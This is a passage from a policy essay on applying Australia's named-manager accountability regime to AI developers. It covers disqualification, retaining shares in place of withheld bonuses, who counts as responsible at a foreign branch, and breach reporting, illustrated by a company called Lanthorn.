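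The statute would also need safety rules for the named managers to follow. Australia's regime refers to a long list of existing financial laws, but AI has few equivalents. Banks and insurers need a licence to operate, which gives regulators considerable influence over whom they employ. AI developers generally do not, so the statute would have to forbid them from employing a disqualified person in a named role and penalise any company that did.

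Holding back bonuses would probably have less effect at an AI company than at a bank, because a founder may own billions of dollars of shares that do not count as variable pay, and a non-executive director may receive no bonus. For such people, the legislature would have to rely on disqualification or require them to hold some of their shares for several years.

Location is another difficulty. Australia's regime applies to a foreign bank only through its Australian branch. If Australia copied this rule for AI, an American developer might name the head of its Sydney sales office, who had no say over how the company trained or tested its models. An American law could cover the people at headquarters, but an Australian one would need a broader test, such as whether the person helped decide to release the model in Australia.

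Naming managers could have helped at Lanthorn. The company would have had to identify in advance who was responsible for approving the release, and that person could not easily have claimed that the safety memo was someone else's concern. If the law had also copied Australia's reporting rule, Lanthorn would have had to notify the regulator within 30 days of having reasonable grounds to believe that a named person had breached a duty. The regulator might then have learned of a failure before anyone was hurt, although a company that did not want to report a breach might avoid looking for one.

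The greatest danger is that the head of safety would take the blame for other people's decisions. Lanthorn's head of safety could ask for a delay but not impose one. The law should therefore name the person who can stop a release as well as the person who tests the model. The regime would be punishing the wrong people if the regulator disqualified several heads of safety but no chief executives or directors, or if good candidates began refusing the safety job.
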